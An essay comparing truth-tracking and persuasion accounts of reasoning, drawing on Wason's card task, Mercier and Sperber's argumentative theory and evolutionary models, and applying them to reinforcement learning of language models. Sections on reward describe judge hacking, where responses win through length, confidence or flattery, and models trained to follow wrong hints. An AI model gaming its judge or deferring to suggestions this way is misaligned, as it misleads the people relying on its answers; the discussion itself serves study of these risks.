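# Would reasoning that emerges from instrumental pressure track truth or persuasion?

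## What reasoning is, and what it can be selected for

Reasoning means reaching or defending a conclusion through reasons that the reasoner is aware of. Philosophers since antiquity have mostly seen it as a tool for finding the truth. Some psychologists now think it evolved for arguing with other people, and others stress how well it serves a person's standing with an audience. The dispute now has practical importance because developers train AI systems to reason by rewarding results, and the rewarded result can be a correct answer or just one that somebody liked.

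In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a card puzzle that illustrates what needs explaining. Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. Someone proposes the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four?

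Most people pick the A alone, or the A and the 2. The right answer is the A and the 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, and the A could have an odd number on its back, while the 7 could have a vowel. The 2 doesn't need to be turned because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. The K is irrelevant because the rule puts no condition on consonants.

About one person in ten solves this puzzle alone, according to the literature reviewed in *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011). *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments and found that, for abstract rules like this one, the correct pair made up 19% of the four standard answers, a count that excludes other combinations of cards. Small groups that discuss the puzzle do better, with success rates between 50% and 70% in the three experiments that *Belief Bias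 in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) summarises.

The rule's content also affects how well people do. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards stand for drinkers, the share of correct answers in the pooled data rises to 64%. The logic is the same, since participants need to check the beer drinker and the person who is under age. But the task is a little different, because they are looking for people who may be breaking the rule, not testing whether the rule is true. So people can look for counterexamples, though they mostly don't when the cards show letters and numbers.

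Wason attributed the error to confirmation bias, a wish to find cards that support the rule. That would make it related to myside bias, the tendency to find and favour reasons for what one already believes or has to defend. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more mundane explanation, that people seem to match cards to the words in the rule, whatever the rule claims. When the rule is changed to "if there is a vowel on one side, there is *not* an even number on the other", people still tend to choose the cards it mentions, the A and the 2, which are now the ones that could break it. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and called the number embarrassing. People perform differently on the task alone than in discussion, but the error they make alone is poor evidence for any particular account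 of what reasoning is for.

### Inference, argument and function

Mercier and Sperber distinguish reasoning from inference. Inference is any process that produces new beliefs, expectations or plans from old ones, and most of it is unconscious. A man who remembers putting his keys in his trousers expects to find them there without needing an argument. He starts reasoning when he also represents his grounds for expecting this, that he put the keys there this morning and hasn't changed since. In people, this means holding the premises consciously in mind. For a machine, it is enough that the reasons appear somewhere as reasons, for instance in written text, and calling this reasoning does not imply that the machine is conscious.

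They add that every argument rests in the end on an intuition that the conclusion follows from the premises. Most people find Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" convincing as soon as they meet it, while philosophers still disagree about why it is a good argument, or whether it is one. How well people reason therefore depends heavily on which arguments seem strong to them, and selection pressure can shape this sense of strength in more than one direction.

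Selection can also act separately on the skill of producing arguments, which means finding and presenting reasons for a conclusion, and the skill of evaluating them, which means judging whether those reasons support it. A speaker gains when the listener accepts the conclusion, but the listener gains only if accepting it was a good idea. Listeners therefore apply what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, weighing how competent and well-meaning the speaker is and checking the message against what they already believe. A mind that is good at producing arguments may not be equally good at evaluating them, or the reverse.

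In this literature, the function of reasoning is meant in the biological sense, as the effect that explains why reasoning evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. Human feet serve for both running and walking, but their flat-footed posture suits walking better, and Mercier and Sperber take that as strong evidence that walking is the main function. They propose testing reasoning the same way, by looking for signature effects, which are strengths and weaknesses we would expect from one function but not another. Occasional usefulness for some purpose is weak evidence that the purpose is reasoning's function, since every account allows that reasoning is sometimes useful for nearly everything.

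### How reward shapes a language model

Machine learning has its own version of selection. A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Developers first fit the model to a huge body of text. It can then give many different responses to the same prompt, some good and some bad. Current models often write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave people and models the same task of gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion from it, and found that longer reasoning improved the models' conclusions more than their evidence gathering.

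Such models, like people, generally do better on Wason's puzzle when the rule is an obligation or prohibition than when it is arbitrary. Abe and colleagues gave 160 versions of the puzzle to nine models with downloadable weights. Without worked examples, the four that reason in writing solved between 40% and 70% of the problems with arbitrary rules and between 67.5% and 100% of those about obligations and prohibitions. Three in four of these rules contained a "not", so the scores are not directly comparable with the human success rate of one in ten. The models also date from 2025 and are well behind the best of late 2026.

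Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that turns some of a model's possible responses into habits. In one common method the model produces a group of responses to the same prompt, say eight, and a program gives each a score, the reward $r_i$. The program then works out how far each response lies above or below the group's average,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. It adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive $A_i$ become more probable and the others less so. If all eight score the same, that prompt teaches nothing. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Whatever kind of working tends to come before high-scoring answers becomes more common.

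The likeness to natural selection is more than a figure of speech. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive for this kind of training the equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

Here $T$ is the average level of some trait in the model's outputs, $s$ is how strongly a given output shows the trait, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The second term accounts for any change in $s$ for the same output after the step. It is zero for any trait determined by the text alone, so the change in $T$ is then just the covariance. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a confident phrase, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of those by 1.2 and of each of the rest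 by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and confident openings rise from 50% to 60% of answers. This can happen even if the reward had nothing to do with confidence, as long as confident answers were rewarded more often.

Soubki and colleagues observed this in a very small model, with half a billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only for correct answers. Each training prompt also contained a suggestion from "another person", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the run. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models from the runs where the suggestion had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one, and switched answers when the suggestion changed. Models from the 10% and 25% runs, and from runs with no suggestions, showed almost no such effect. With several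 options to choose from, following a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing blindly, which is probably why the models learned to do it. The models replied with a single letter and no working, so the experiment concerns answers more than reasoning, but it shows that rewarding correct answers can produce a habit that stops tracking truth once conditions change.

Selection also depends on what the model can already produce. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning works largely by picking among strategies the model had seen in earlier training data and matching them to different problems. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played a game in which a familiar action usually worked and a rarer one was sometimes better. When the rare action had appeared often enough in the earlier data (once in 23 decisions), 9 of 10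 runs with small groups learned when to switch, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When it was rarer, training entrenched the familiar action and made the model play worse than it would have with no training. So a developer who rewards good arguments will get whichever arguments earn the most reward among those the model was already apt to produce.

What reasoning is selected for then depends on where the reward comes from. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check against a correct answer. In the scheme that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if not. For code, the check can be to run the program against a set of tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and hard for the model to manipulate directly, which seems fair compared with the alternatives.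 But the check covers only the final answer, so a correct answer gets the full reward even if the reasoning behind it is muddled or invented. A lucky guess does too, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that models under this reward have an incentive to guess when uncertain.

For most questions that people argue about, no such check exists, so the reward has to come from a judge, the person or model that decides which answer or argument to accept. Often people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences and use its predictions as the reward. How well the reward tracks truth is then limited by the judge's accuracy, which is how often its verdict matches the correct answer where one is known. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gains reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing what the designers wanted. Judge hacking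 is the more exact name when the flaw lies in a judge's errors, as when a response wins because it is long, confident or flattering.

Instrumental pressure is selection or training that favours a trait because it helps to obtain something else. It doesn't require the model to want anything. Similarly, a person can argue in ways that evolution favoured because they brought allies or offspring, while thinking only about the argument. The forum post *Physics of RL* distinguishes behaviour that earns high reward without any thought of reward from reasoning that takes reward as its goal, and uses a toy model to study when training favours the latter.

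### Truth-tracking and persuasion

Truth-tracking means reaching conclusions that are usually true and that would have differed had the facts differed. The second condition excludes answers that are right by coincidence. For example, a person who always turns over the cards that the rule mentions will get Wason's puzzle right whenever the second half of the rule contains a "not" and the first half does not. That person isn't tracking the truth, because they would choose the same cards for the rule without the "not", and would then be wrong. Soubki and colleagues' hint-following models would likewise score well for as long as the hints happened to be right.

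Persuasion means changing what an audience believes or chooses, whether or not the new belief is true. Suppose five people are discussing the four cards. One of them works out that the answer is A and 7 but explains it badly, and the other four stay with A and 2. That person's reasoning tracked the truth but persuaded no one. At another table, a fluent speaker persuades the only person with the right answer to abandon it. Someone who explains the 7 so clearly that the whole table accepts it has also persuaded them, this time of something true. A pressure to persuade is harmless, even useful, wherever it is reliably harder to persuade people of false conclusions than true ones. The rival accounts disagree mostly about how often that holds, and for which audiences.

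Three pressures might have shaped reasoning. The first is success in action. People who reason well about predators, tools or investments do better than people who reason badly, and a model that solves the sum gets the reward. Mercier and Sperber describe this as the majority view among psychologists of reasoning, but they reject it as the main explanation. They propose a second pressure, the exchange of arguments, in which speakers need reasons to convince wary listeners, and listeners need to weigh those reasons to learn from others without being fooled. The third is the approval of an audience whose opinion matters. On this account, reasoning is rewarded whenever listeners end up agreeing with the speaker or thinking better of them, and truth matters only to the extent that the audience can notice when it is missing. When a model's reward is a judge's verdict, its training applies this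 third pressure directly.

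## The view that success in action selects for true belief

People who expect reasoning to track truth usually have some version of this argument in mind:

1. Actions succeed more often when true beliefs guide them.
2. Selection favours creatures whose actions succeed.
3. So selection favours faculties that produce true beliefs.

In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) take as their default presumption that evolution favors true beliefs because they help animals act successfully. An animal that expects water to the north when it lies to the south will go thirsty. They add that only an oracle could keep producing true beliefs without evidence. So if the argument works, evolution gives us faculties whose output depends on the facts, as truth-tracking requires, and not just a stock of beliefs that happen to be true.

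The argument also depends on the world varying, because where nothing changes, a fixed response works as well as a belief and takes fewer resources. In *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of a 1996 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2012) states his Environmental Complexity Thesis, that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, finds support for the thesis even in bacteria, where species that face more complex surroundings have more of the proteins that detect and relay signals.

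The classical account extends this view to reasoning. Mercier and Sperber trace it to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, and find it among psychologists who distinguish fast, intuitive thinking ("system 1") from slow, deliberate reasoning ("system 2"). Daniel Kahneman holds that reasoning improves our thinking by correcting intuition's mistakes. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but they can work out that it costs 5. Jonathan Evans and David Over hold that conscious reasoning lets us deal with novelty and anticipate the future. Keith Stanovich also thinks the main function of reasoning is to improve the individual reasoner's thinking.

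### When false beliefs pay

Selection works on what happens regularly, so a serious exception to the first premise has to be a kind of false belief that helps repeatedly. Single cases where a true belief is fatal are easy to invent, but they don't meet that standard. The philosopher Stephen Stich imagined Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had thought it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. Stich himself regarded such cases as freak occurrences.

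McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that are helpful. They required that the belief itself help, not merely the system that produces it, and that it be a real belief rather than a cautious habit. They rejected delusions, religious belief and self-deception, either for lack of evidence or because these looked like by-products of something else. They accepted only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's family or one's prospects.

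Their most striking evidence comes from a study of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, in the late 1980s. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low, even after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis and number of symptoms. This is still only a correlation. Men who could feel themselves declining in ways the questionnaires missed might have been both more accepting and closer to death.

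McKay and Dennett think that positive illusions, even if they do help, are a narrow exception, and that true beliefs usually aid survival. Their reply to critics, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), reports that some doubted there was any convincing case of a useful false belief, while others thought such beliefs so obviously common that nobody should call useful true belief the default.

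### The rustle in the grass

Stich's more general objection was to the step from the premises to the conclusion. Selection favours whatever leads to more offspring. True belief is one way to have more offspring, and a tendency to make the less harmful of two mistakes may be another. For example, an animal that avoids a harmless food loses a meal, but it may die if it eats a poisonous one. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed error management theory, which explains many human biases in this way.

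Suppose an animal hears a rustle. Staying put when there is a predator costs it 100, fleeing when there isn't one costs 1, and the right response costs nothing. If $p$ is the chance of a predator, staying costs $100p$ on average and fleeing costs $1-p$. Fleeing is the better choice when

$$100p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{101}.$$

Now let $p$ be 2%. Over 1,000 such rustles, an animal that always stays meets 20 predators and loses 2,000, while one that always flees loses 980. If the second animal flees because it always believes "predator", it is wrong 980 times. It still does better than a neighbour that stays because it always believes "no predator", even though the neighbour is right 980 times.

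But a third animal could believe that there is a 2% chance of a predator, and flee. It would do exactly as well as the animal that is nearly always wrong, and its belief would be accurate. McKay and Dennett make this reply using the example of crossing a road. We look both ways even when we're almost sure that nothing is coming, and nobody would infer that we believe a car is coming. McKay and Efferson conclude that if the bias lies only in behaviour, error management is a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice, which weighs each outcome by its probability. To derive biased beliefs from error management, you have to assume some limit on the creature's ability to hold probabilities and revise them properly.

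Some creatures surely have such limits, but people can at least sometimes keep the two things apart, as when they insure a house they don't expect to burn down.

Keeping them apart also helps when the stakes change. Suppose food becomes scarce, so that running away from a meal now means a loss of 10. Fleeing is worthwhile only if the chance of a predator is above 1 in 11, so at 2% the animal should stay. An animal with the accurate belief can adjust at once, but one that simply believes "predator" will keep running unless it unlearns the belief.

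*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) presents a model in which accuracy and bias evolve together. Its example is a jellyfish that feels ambiguous touches and may flee. Two traits can evolve: how well its sensors separate predators from harmless contact, and how strong a touch must be before it swims off. Better sensors use energy (a blowfly's retina takes 8% of the fly's supply). The best threshold depends on the difference between the harm from fleeing harmless contact and the harm from ignoring a predator, and the best sensor accuracy depends on their sum. A deadlier predator therefore favours both sharper senses and a readiness to flee on weak evidence, so jumpy behaviour doesn't show that an animal is badly informed. But if sensors are still poor when one error becomes far more harmful than the other, the jellyfish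 that does best ignores touch and swims all the time.

### Fitness beats truth

A more radical challenge comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens et al., 2017) compares two strategies for choosing among sensory signals. A creature using the "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world given each signal, then picks the signal whose most probable state has the highest fitness. A creature using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages fitness over all the states each signal might indicate, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the signal with the highest average.

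In their example there are three foods and two signals. Their figures give these chances:

| | Payoff | Chance given signal A | Chance given signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Food 2 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Food 3 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |
| Average payoff | | 5 | 6.6 |

The Truth creature takes A to mean food 2 and B to mean food 3, so it chooses A and gets 5 on average. The Fitness-only creature chooses B and gets 6.6. Over many generations, the Fitness-only creature drives the Truth creature to extinction.

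The theorem generalises this. Over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, Prakash and colleagues put the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates at no less than $(|X|-3)/(|X|-1)$, where $|X|$ is the number of percepts the creature can have. With 11 percepts the minimum is 80%, and it approaches 100% as the number of percepts grows. They assume that both creatures have the same fixed senses and already know the payoffs and the priors.

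The name "Truth" is misleading here. Both creatures start from the same accurate probabilities. The losing one ignores most of them and acts as if its best guess were certain, like the animal that hears a rustle, concludes that there is probably no predator, and stays. The winner uses all of its information about the world. Its strategy is defined as choosing the highest average payoff, so it is almost true by definition that it never averages less than its rival. The 80% figure is less secure, because the proof counts every pairing of the two creatures' favourite options as equally likely. Both creatures use the same payoffs and probabilities, so they should agree more often than the proof assumes.

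Hoffman draws a much larger conclusion, that perception is like a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but don't resemble anything inside the machine. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that this amounts to accurate perception of payoffs. Hoffman lists this among several criticisms in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019).

### One set of beliefs, many goals

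Perceiving only payoffs works well for a creature with one goal, but it can fail a creature with several. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. To lay eggs, the frog only needs to tell good pools from bad ones, so pools that are too salty and pools that are too fresh can look the same to it. But if the best food lives in fresh water, the frog also needs to tell those two kinds of pool apart when it is hungry, and it can't.

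Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each creature saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green, and made 100 choices in its life. It knew what each amount was worth for its current task and could adjust its choices, but it could not change which amounts looked red. Its perception counted as veridical if all the amounts below some point looked one color and all those above it looked the other. When there was only one possible task, veridical perception came to dominate in 8% of the simulations, mostly by luck. It came to dominate in 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

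Seeing two colours in the right order captures only a little of the truth. The result also depends on payoffs that follow smooth curves, so that neighbouring amounts are usually worth about the same. If payoffs varied at random from one amount to the next, grouping neighbouring amounts together would have no advantage, however many tasks there were. The theorem of Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, covers payoffs of every shape. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the things that matter to a creature vary in an orderly way with the world, as food, water, distance and temperature mostly do.

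Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplies a general proof. Take two states of the world, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let $f(w)$ be what a state is worth for a given task. The cost of failing to tell the two apart depends on

$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2)=\mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big],$$

the squared difference in their worth, averaged over all the tasks the creature faces. If this is above zero, confusing them does some harm. If it is zero, confusing them is free. Selection on a fixed perceptual system with enough capacity thus favours exactly the distinctions that the creature's tasks require, and the victory of fitness over truth reappears as the case of a single task. The mathematics applies to any fixed representation that has to serve several goals, including one that a machine learns.

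### From pools and predators to abstract questions

This argument is a good defence of the accuracy of beliefs about things that people act on. It is a much weaker defence of abstract reasoning, because a reasoner can lose a distinction that affects no task without performing any worse. For example, whether there is a largest prime number made no difference to our ancestors' survival or reproduction, so selection can't have directly favoured the right answer.

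Selection for success in action could have favoured a general reasoning skill. The inference "If it had rained, the ground would be wet; it's dry; so it hasn't rained" has the same form as steps in many mathematical proofs, and someone who can reliably make such inferences about the weather might be able to make them about anything. Mercier and Sperber agree that reasoning can deal with any subject, but the skill may not carry over from one subject to another. People do much better on the drinking-age version of Wason's card puzzle than on the vowel version, which is some evidence that it doesn't, though the two tasks aren't quite alike. A similar doubt applies to AI systems trained on verifiable rewards, whose developers choose which abstract answers to reward.

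Abstract beliefs are also the ones that harm the believer least when they are wrong. McKay and Dennett suggest that when experience is unlikely to contradict a flattering belief about oneself, evolution should favour erring on the pleasant side. The same reasoning extends to beliefs about the cosmos or the proper form of government. A person can be wrong about these for a lifetime without material harm, so comfort or the neighbours' approval can determine what that person believes.

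Mercier and Sperber challenge the classical account itself. They say that reasoning can correct an intuition but can also introduce new mistakes, and that when people reason about a conclusion they have already reached by intuition, they tend to rationalise it more than correct it. They cite 1976 work by Evans and Wason. Learning in general helps animals deal with novelty and the future, so the need to do so doesn't explain why people also need reasons. The classical account also has to show that the benefits of reasoning are large enough to explain why people reason despite the drawbacks.

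A defender could answer that if success in action has already made our intuitions reliable, the reasons we find for them will mostly support truths. That may be so, but then reasoning would have few errors to correct. And if reasoning evolved to correct intuitions, we would expect people to look hardest for faults in their own first answers. Their habit of looking for support for those answers makes more sense if reasoning evolved for arguing with other people.

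## The view that reasoning evolved for argument

People depend on what others tell them, and they can check very little of it for themselves. Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning evolved to deal with this problem. Their argumentative theory of reasoning runs as follows:

1. Communication lasts only if it benefits both sides. Speakers who gain nothing from it stop talking, and listeners who lose by it stop listening.
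2. Speakers can often gain by misleading their listeners, which threatens the whole arrangement.
3. Listeners protect themselves through epistemic vigilance.
4. Vigilant listeners also turn away true and useful messages when they have no grounds for trusting the speaker.
5. A speaker whom nobody takes on trust can offer reasons.
6. Listeners assess the reasons and accept the message if the reasons are good enough.

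Dishonesty is less of a problem where signals are hard to fake. Only a strong deer can carry large antlers, so the antlers are good evidence of strength. Human speech takes little effort by comparison. Saying "I am not mute" aloud proves that it's true, but almost no other sentence can be proved just by saying it.

Children as young as three show vigilance by taking a speaker's competence into account, and between three and six they learn to distrust people who mean harm. When a message clashes with what listeners already believe, they can reject it, revise the old belief, or revise their opinion of the speaker. Rejecting the message is safe, but they may miss something worth knowing.

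A speaker who lacks the listener's trust may be able to earn it, for instance by mentioning that she is a doctor. Otherwise she can start from something the listener already accepts and show that it leads to her conclusion. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he says that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She still has to take his word that line A wasn't working, but she can see for herself why that is a reason to change.

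Both speaker and listener can gain when the speaker gives reasons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener gains 1 from each true message she believes and loses 4 from each false one, and that 70% of a speaker's messages are true. If she believes everything he says, she averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per message. She does better to ignore him, but then he can't influence her. Now suppose he gives reasons, and she judges them well enough to accept 90% of his true messages and only 10% of his false ones. She averages 0.63 − 0.12 = 0.51, and he gets 66% of his messages accepted. But if she still accepted 90% of the true messages and also accepted 60% of the false ones, she would average 0.63 − 0.72 = −0.09 and would do better to ignore him.

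So argument is useful only where listeners can tell good reasons from bad. Mercier and Sperber agree that their theory would make no evolutionary sense if listeners were wholly unable to do this. They describe something like an arms race, at least in some cultures, in which listeners' checks push speakers to improve their arguments, which in turn leads listeners to check more carefully.

### One-sided speakers, demanding listeners

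The habits that help a speaker persuade differ from those that help a listener evaluate an argument. If Martin wants Sarah to choose an apartment in Brooklyn over the one she prefers in Soho, listing Soho's advantages won't persuade her, so he looks for points in favour of Brooklyn and against Soho. If reasoning evolved for argument, we should expect this myside bias in someone who is trying to convince.

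Arguers also save effort by waiting to hear an objection before working out a reply. Martin says that his commute would be shorter from Brooklyn. Sarah answers that hers would be longer, and he points out that she goes to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. Preparing that reply in advance would have been wasted effort if she had instead complained that her new route was unsavoury, or that her commute had been the longer one for years.

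Listeners lose out if they accept a poor argument or reject a good one, so they should be demanding but still recognise a strong argument when they dislike its conclusion. Mercier therefore expects people to be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's.

If that is right, people can reach the truth by arguing even when none of them is impartial. Mercier and Sperber think that people propose much the same wrong answers in a group as they would alone. The group does better because its members reject one another's bad proposals, whereas someone thinking alone has to both argue for an answer and judge it. If every proposal is wrong, the group may reject them all and move on to new ones, which is how it can outdo its best member.

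The exchange can still fail when everyone already agrees, because nobody tests the arguments and people may become surer of what they thought before. Mercier adds that the participants must share some incentives, even if only that everyone is better off with accurate beliefs. The exchange can also fail when the best available arguments support a false conclusion. Geologists in the early twentieth century argued against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, and Mercier and Sperber attribute their mistake to the state of knowledge at the time rather than to poor reasoning.

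### What would count against the theory

Mercier and Sperber want to test the theory on people living now, since prehistoric arguments leave hardly any trace. They predict that:

1. People are competent arguers, even if they do badly at abstract logic, and they reason best in discussion with people who disagree.
2. When people produce arguments, they favour their own claims and attack opposing ones.
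3. When people evaluate arguments and simply want to be well informed, they are much less biased.
4. People who reason alone about an opinion mostly look for ways to defend it, in case someone challenges them.
5. When people reason about a decision, they lean towards the option that is easiest to justify, even if another option is better.

The option that is easiest to justify is usually also the best one, so the fifth prediction distinguishes the theory from the classical account only in the unusual cases where a worse option is easier to justify.

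Mercier and Sperber also name findings that would undermine their theory. If people turned out to be poor arguers, the theory would not be viable. A culture whose members never argued, or couldn't reason, would be a "deadly blow". The theory would also be weakened if people could easily set their bias aside, or if the main features of reasoning fitted some other function better. They concede that other theories yield most of the same predictions, but they think theirs better explains why the biases exist.

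Mercier and Sperber's predictions about bias are harder to refute than they look. They write that true confirmation bias should occur only in argumentative situations, but also that finding it only in argumentative settings would be evidence against their theory. Both claims can hold because they treat solitary thought about a contentious opinion as preparation for an argument. That may be right, but it allows almost any bias in solitary thought to fit the theory.

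Evaluation raises the same difficulty. When supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters crime, each side finds more faults in the studies it disagrees with. Mercier and Sperber say that these readers are mostly producing counterarguments, even though their task was to evaluate. If we count every biased evaluation as production, no result could count against the claimed asymmetry between producing and evaluating arguments. A fair test has to distinguish the two without relying on whether the result is biased. Mercier lists as an open question whether prior beliefs distort our evaluation when we first read or hear an argument.

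### Scientists as arguers

Scientists look like a hard case for the theory because people picture them thinking alone, like Newton or Einstein. In *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, Mercier and Heintz (2013) argue that scientists have the same biases as everyone else, that good arguments change their minds, and that scientific reasoning differs from everyday reasoning because of the institutions of science.

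They are careful about what counts as bias. A scientist who doubts a surprising result may be reasoning perfectly well. Suppose she is 99% sure of a theory, and studies of a certain kind give the wrong answer one time in ten. After one such study contradicts the theory, she should still be about 92% sure of it:

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 0.92.$$

To show real myside bias, a scientist has to be more stubborn than this kind of calculation allows.

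Mercier and Heintz cite a 1977 experiment in which physical scientists, psychologists and ministers of religion tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. The experimenters told them that 2, 4, 6 fitted the rule, and they could propose other sequences to test their guesses. The scientists often stuck to guesses that the evidence had refuted, and fewer than 40% found the rule. The ministers seemed better at questioning their guesses. The puzzle had nothing to do with the scientists' fields, so the result is weak evidence about how scientists work, as Mercier and Heintz acknowledge.

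One-sidedness can even help science when the scientist happens to be on the right track. Mercier and Sperber suggest that it may have driven Darwin to pursue natural selection so obsessively. But they ask how many Paleys there are for each Darwin, referring to William Paley, who argued at length that living things were designed. A scientific community needs some way to tell the two apart, and on this theory it relies on other scientists to assess their arguments.

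### Does it pay to spread your own beliefs?

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, asks how I benefit from making you believe what I believe. Making you believe whatever suits me would obviously be useful, but myside bias helps me persuade you of what I already believe, and your believing that may not suit me. For example, if I tell you where to find food, you may help gather more for both of us, or you may leave me with less.

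He then goes through the cases according to who has the better evidence:

- **We have the same evidence.** I am as likely as you are to be the one who has misread it, so on average I gain nothing by winning you over.
- **I have more evidence and know it.** I should simply show it to you, and I don't need a biased search for reasons to do that.
- **I have more evidence but don't know it.** A habit of always pushing my own view might help here, but it would make me push just as hard when my evidence is worse than yours.

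According to Dogramaci, Mercier replied that it is best for both people to start by assuming they are right and let their listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. But Dogramaci sees no reason why two people who stand firm should find the truth more efficiently than two who readily give way when they meet disagreement.

A fuller defence appeals to the division of labour. *The Enigma of Reason*, the 2017 book that Dogramaci is criticising, gives the example of two engineers choosing a bridge design. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Each could research the pros and cons of both designs. Or each could make the case for the design they favour, and they could then judge each other's arguments. The second way, each has to find only half as many arguments, and together they still cover everything.

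Dogramaci answers that bridges are unusual, because the reasons for and against most everyday choices aren't hard to find, and when we miss them, the cause is usually myside bias. He allows that specialising might help mathematicians looking for long proofs, but doubts that it helps ordinary reasoning. If people do search better when they argue for one side, that fact about human minds also needs an explanation.

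This criticism is strongest if the bias favours whatever the speaker believes. But Mercier and Sperber wrote in a 2011 reply to their critics that people argue for whatever it benefits them to have others believe. The psychologist Christopher Wolfe had told them of an experiment in which students wrote essays defending a side that the experimenters chose. The essays were just as one-sided when the students disagreed with that side. Mercier and Sperber gave this little weight because the students had ready-made arguments, but it suggests that the bias can follow the position a person has to defend, which would help them persuade others of it.

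This view still doesn't explain why people defend beliefs that don't benefit them. Possibly people gain from others sharing their beliefs often enough for the rough rule "defend what you believe" to work. For example, Martin believes that Brooklyn is the better choice, and he also gains if Sarah comes to believe it. But nobody has shown that the rule benefits people on average, and Dogramaci is right to ask for an argument.

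The philosopher Andy Norman proposes instead that the main function of reasoning is to align intentions. People who want to act together need to settle on the same plan. Imagine two hunters who will catch nothing unless they go to the same valley. They have the same evidence about where the game is, yet each gains if the other agrees, so Norman's proposal explains why sharing a view has some value in the first of Dogramaci's cases. It doesn't explain why either hunter should argue for one valley when they could accept the other's choice. It also makes truth less important, because if the game leaves at noon, going together to either valley is better than arguing for a long time.

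Dogramaci also asks why evolution left us so bad at unbiased thinking when we're alone, since a hunter-gatherer would surely have benefited from it often. Mercier and Sperber would probably answer that intuition guides most of our actions, whether or not we have company. That reduces the need for solitary reasoning, but it doesn't show that better solitary reasoning would have been useless.

### Reasons as justifications

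*The Enigma of Reason* also gives reasoning a second function: justifying ourselves and evaluating other people's justifications. Suppose someone refuses to lend a friend money and explains that lending ruins friendships. In the passages that Dogramaci quotes, the book presents such explanations as a way of managing reputations. Others learn from them what to expect of the speaker and whom to trust, which makes it easier for people to coordinate. People choose the reasons they give mostly for their value as justifications, and less for whether those reasons actually moved them.

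Dogramaci finds this mysterious because he doesn't see how reasons that are often invented can help anyone predict what the speaker will do or decide whether to trust them. He compares the proposal to saying that we sleep in order to rest, which leaves out what rest does for us.

One possible answer is that a stated reason commits the speaker, and the book does mention commitments. The reluctant lender may really have wanted to keep the money for a holiday. But he gave a general reason, so he will look like a hypocrite if he lends to someone else next week. Others can now predict his behaviour a little better, even though he misled them about his motive. This works only if people remember one another's reasons and punish inconsistency. Otherwise, a speaker can give whatever reason sounds best at the time.

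### Rival functions

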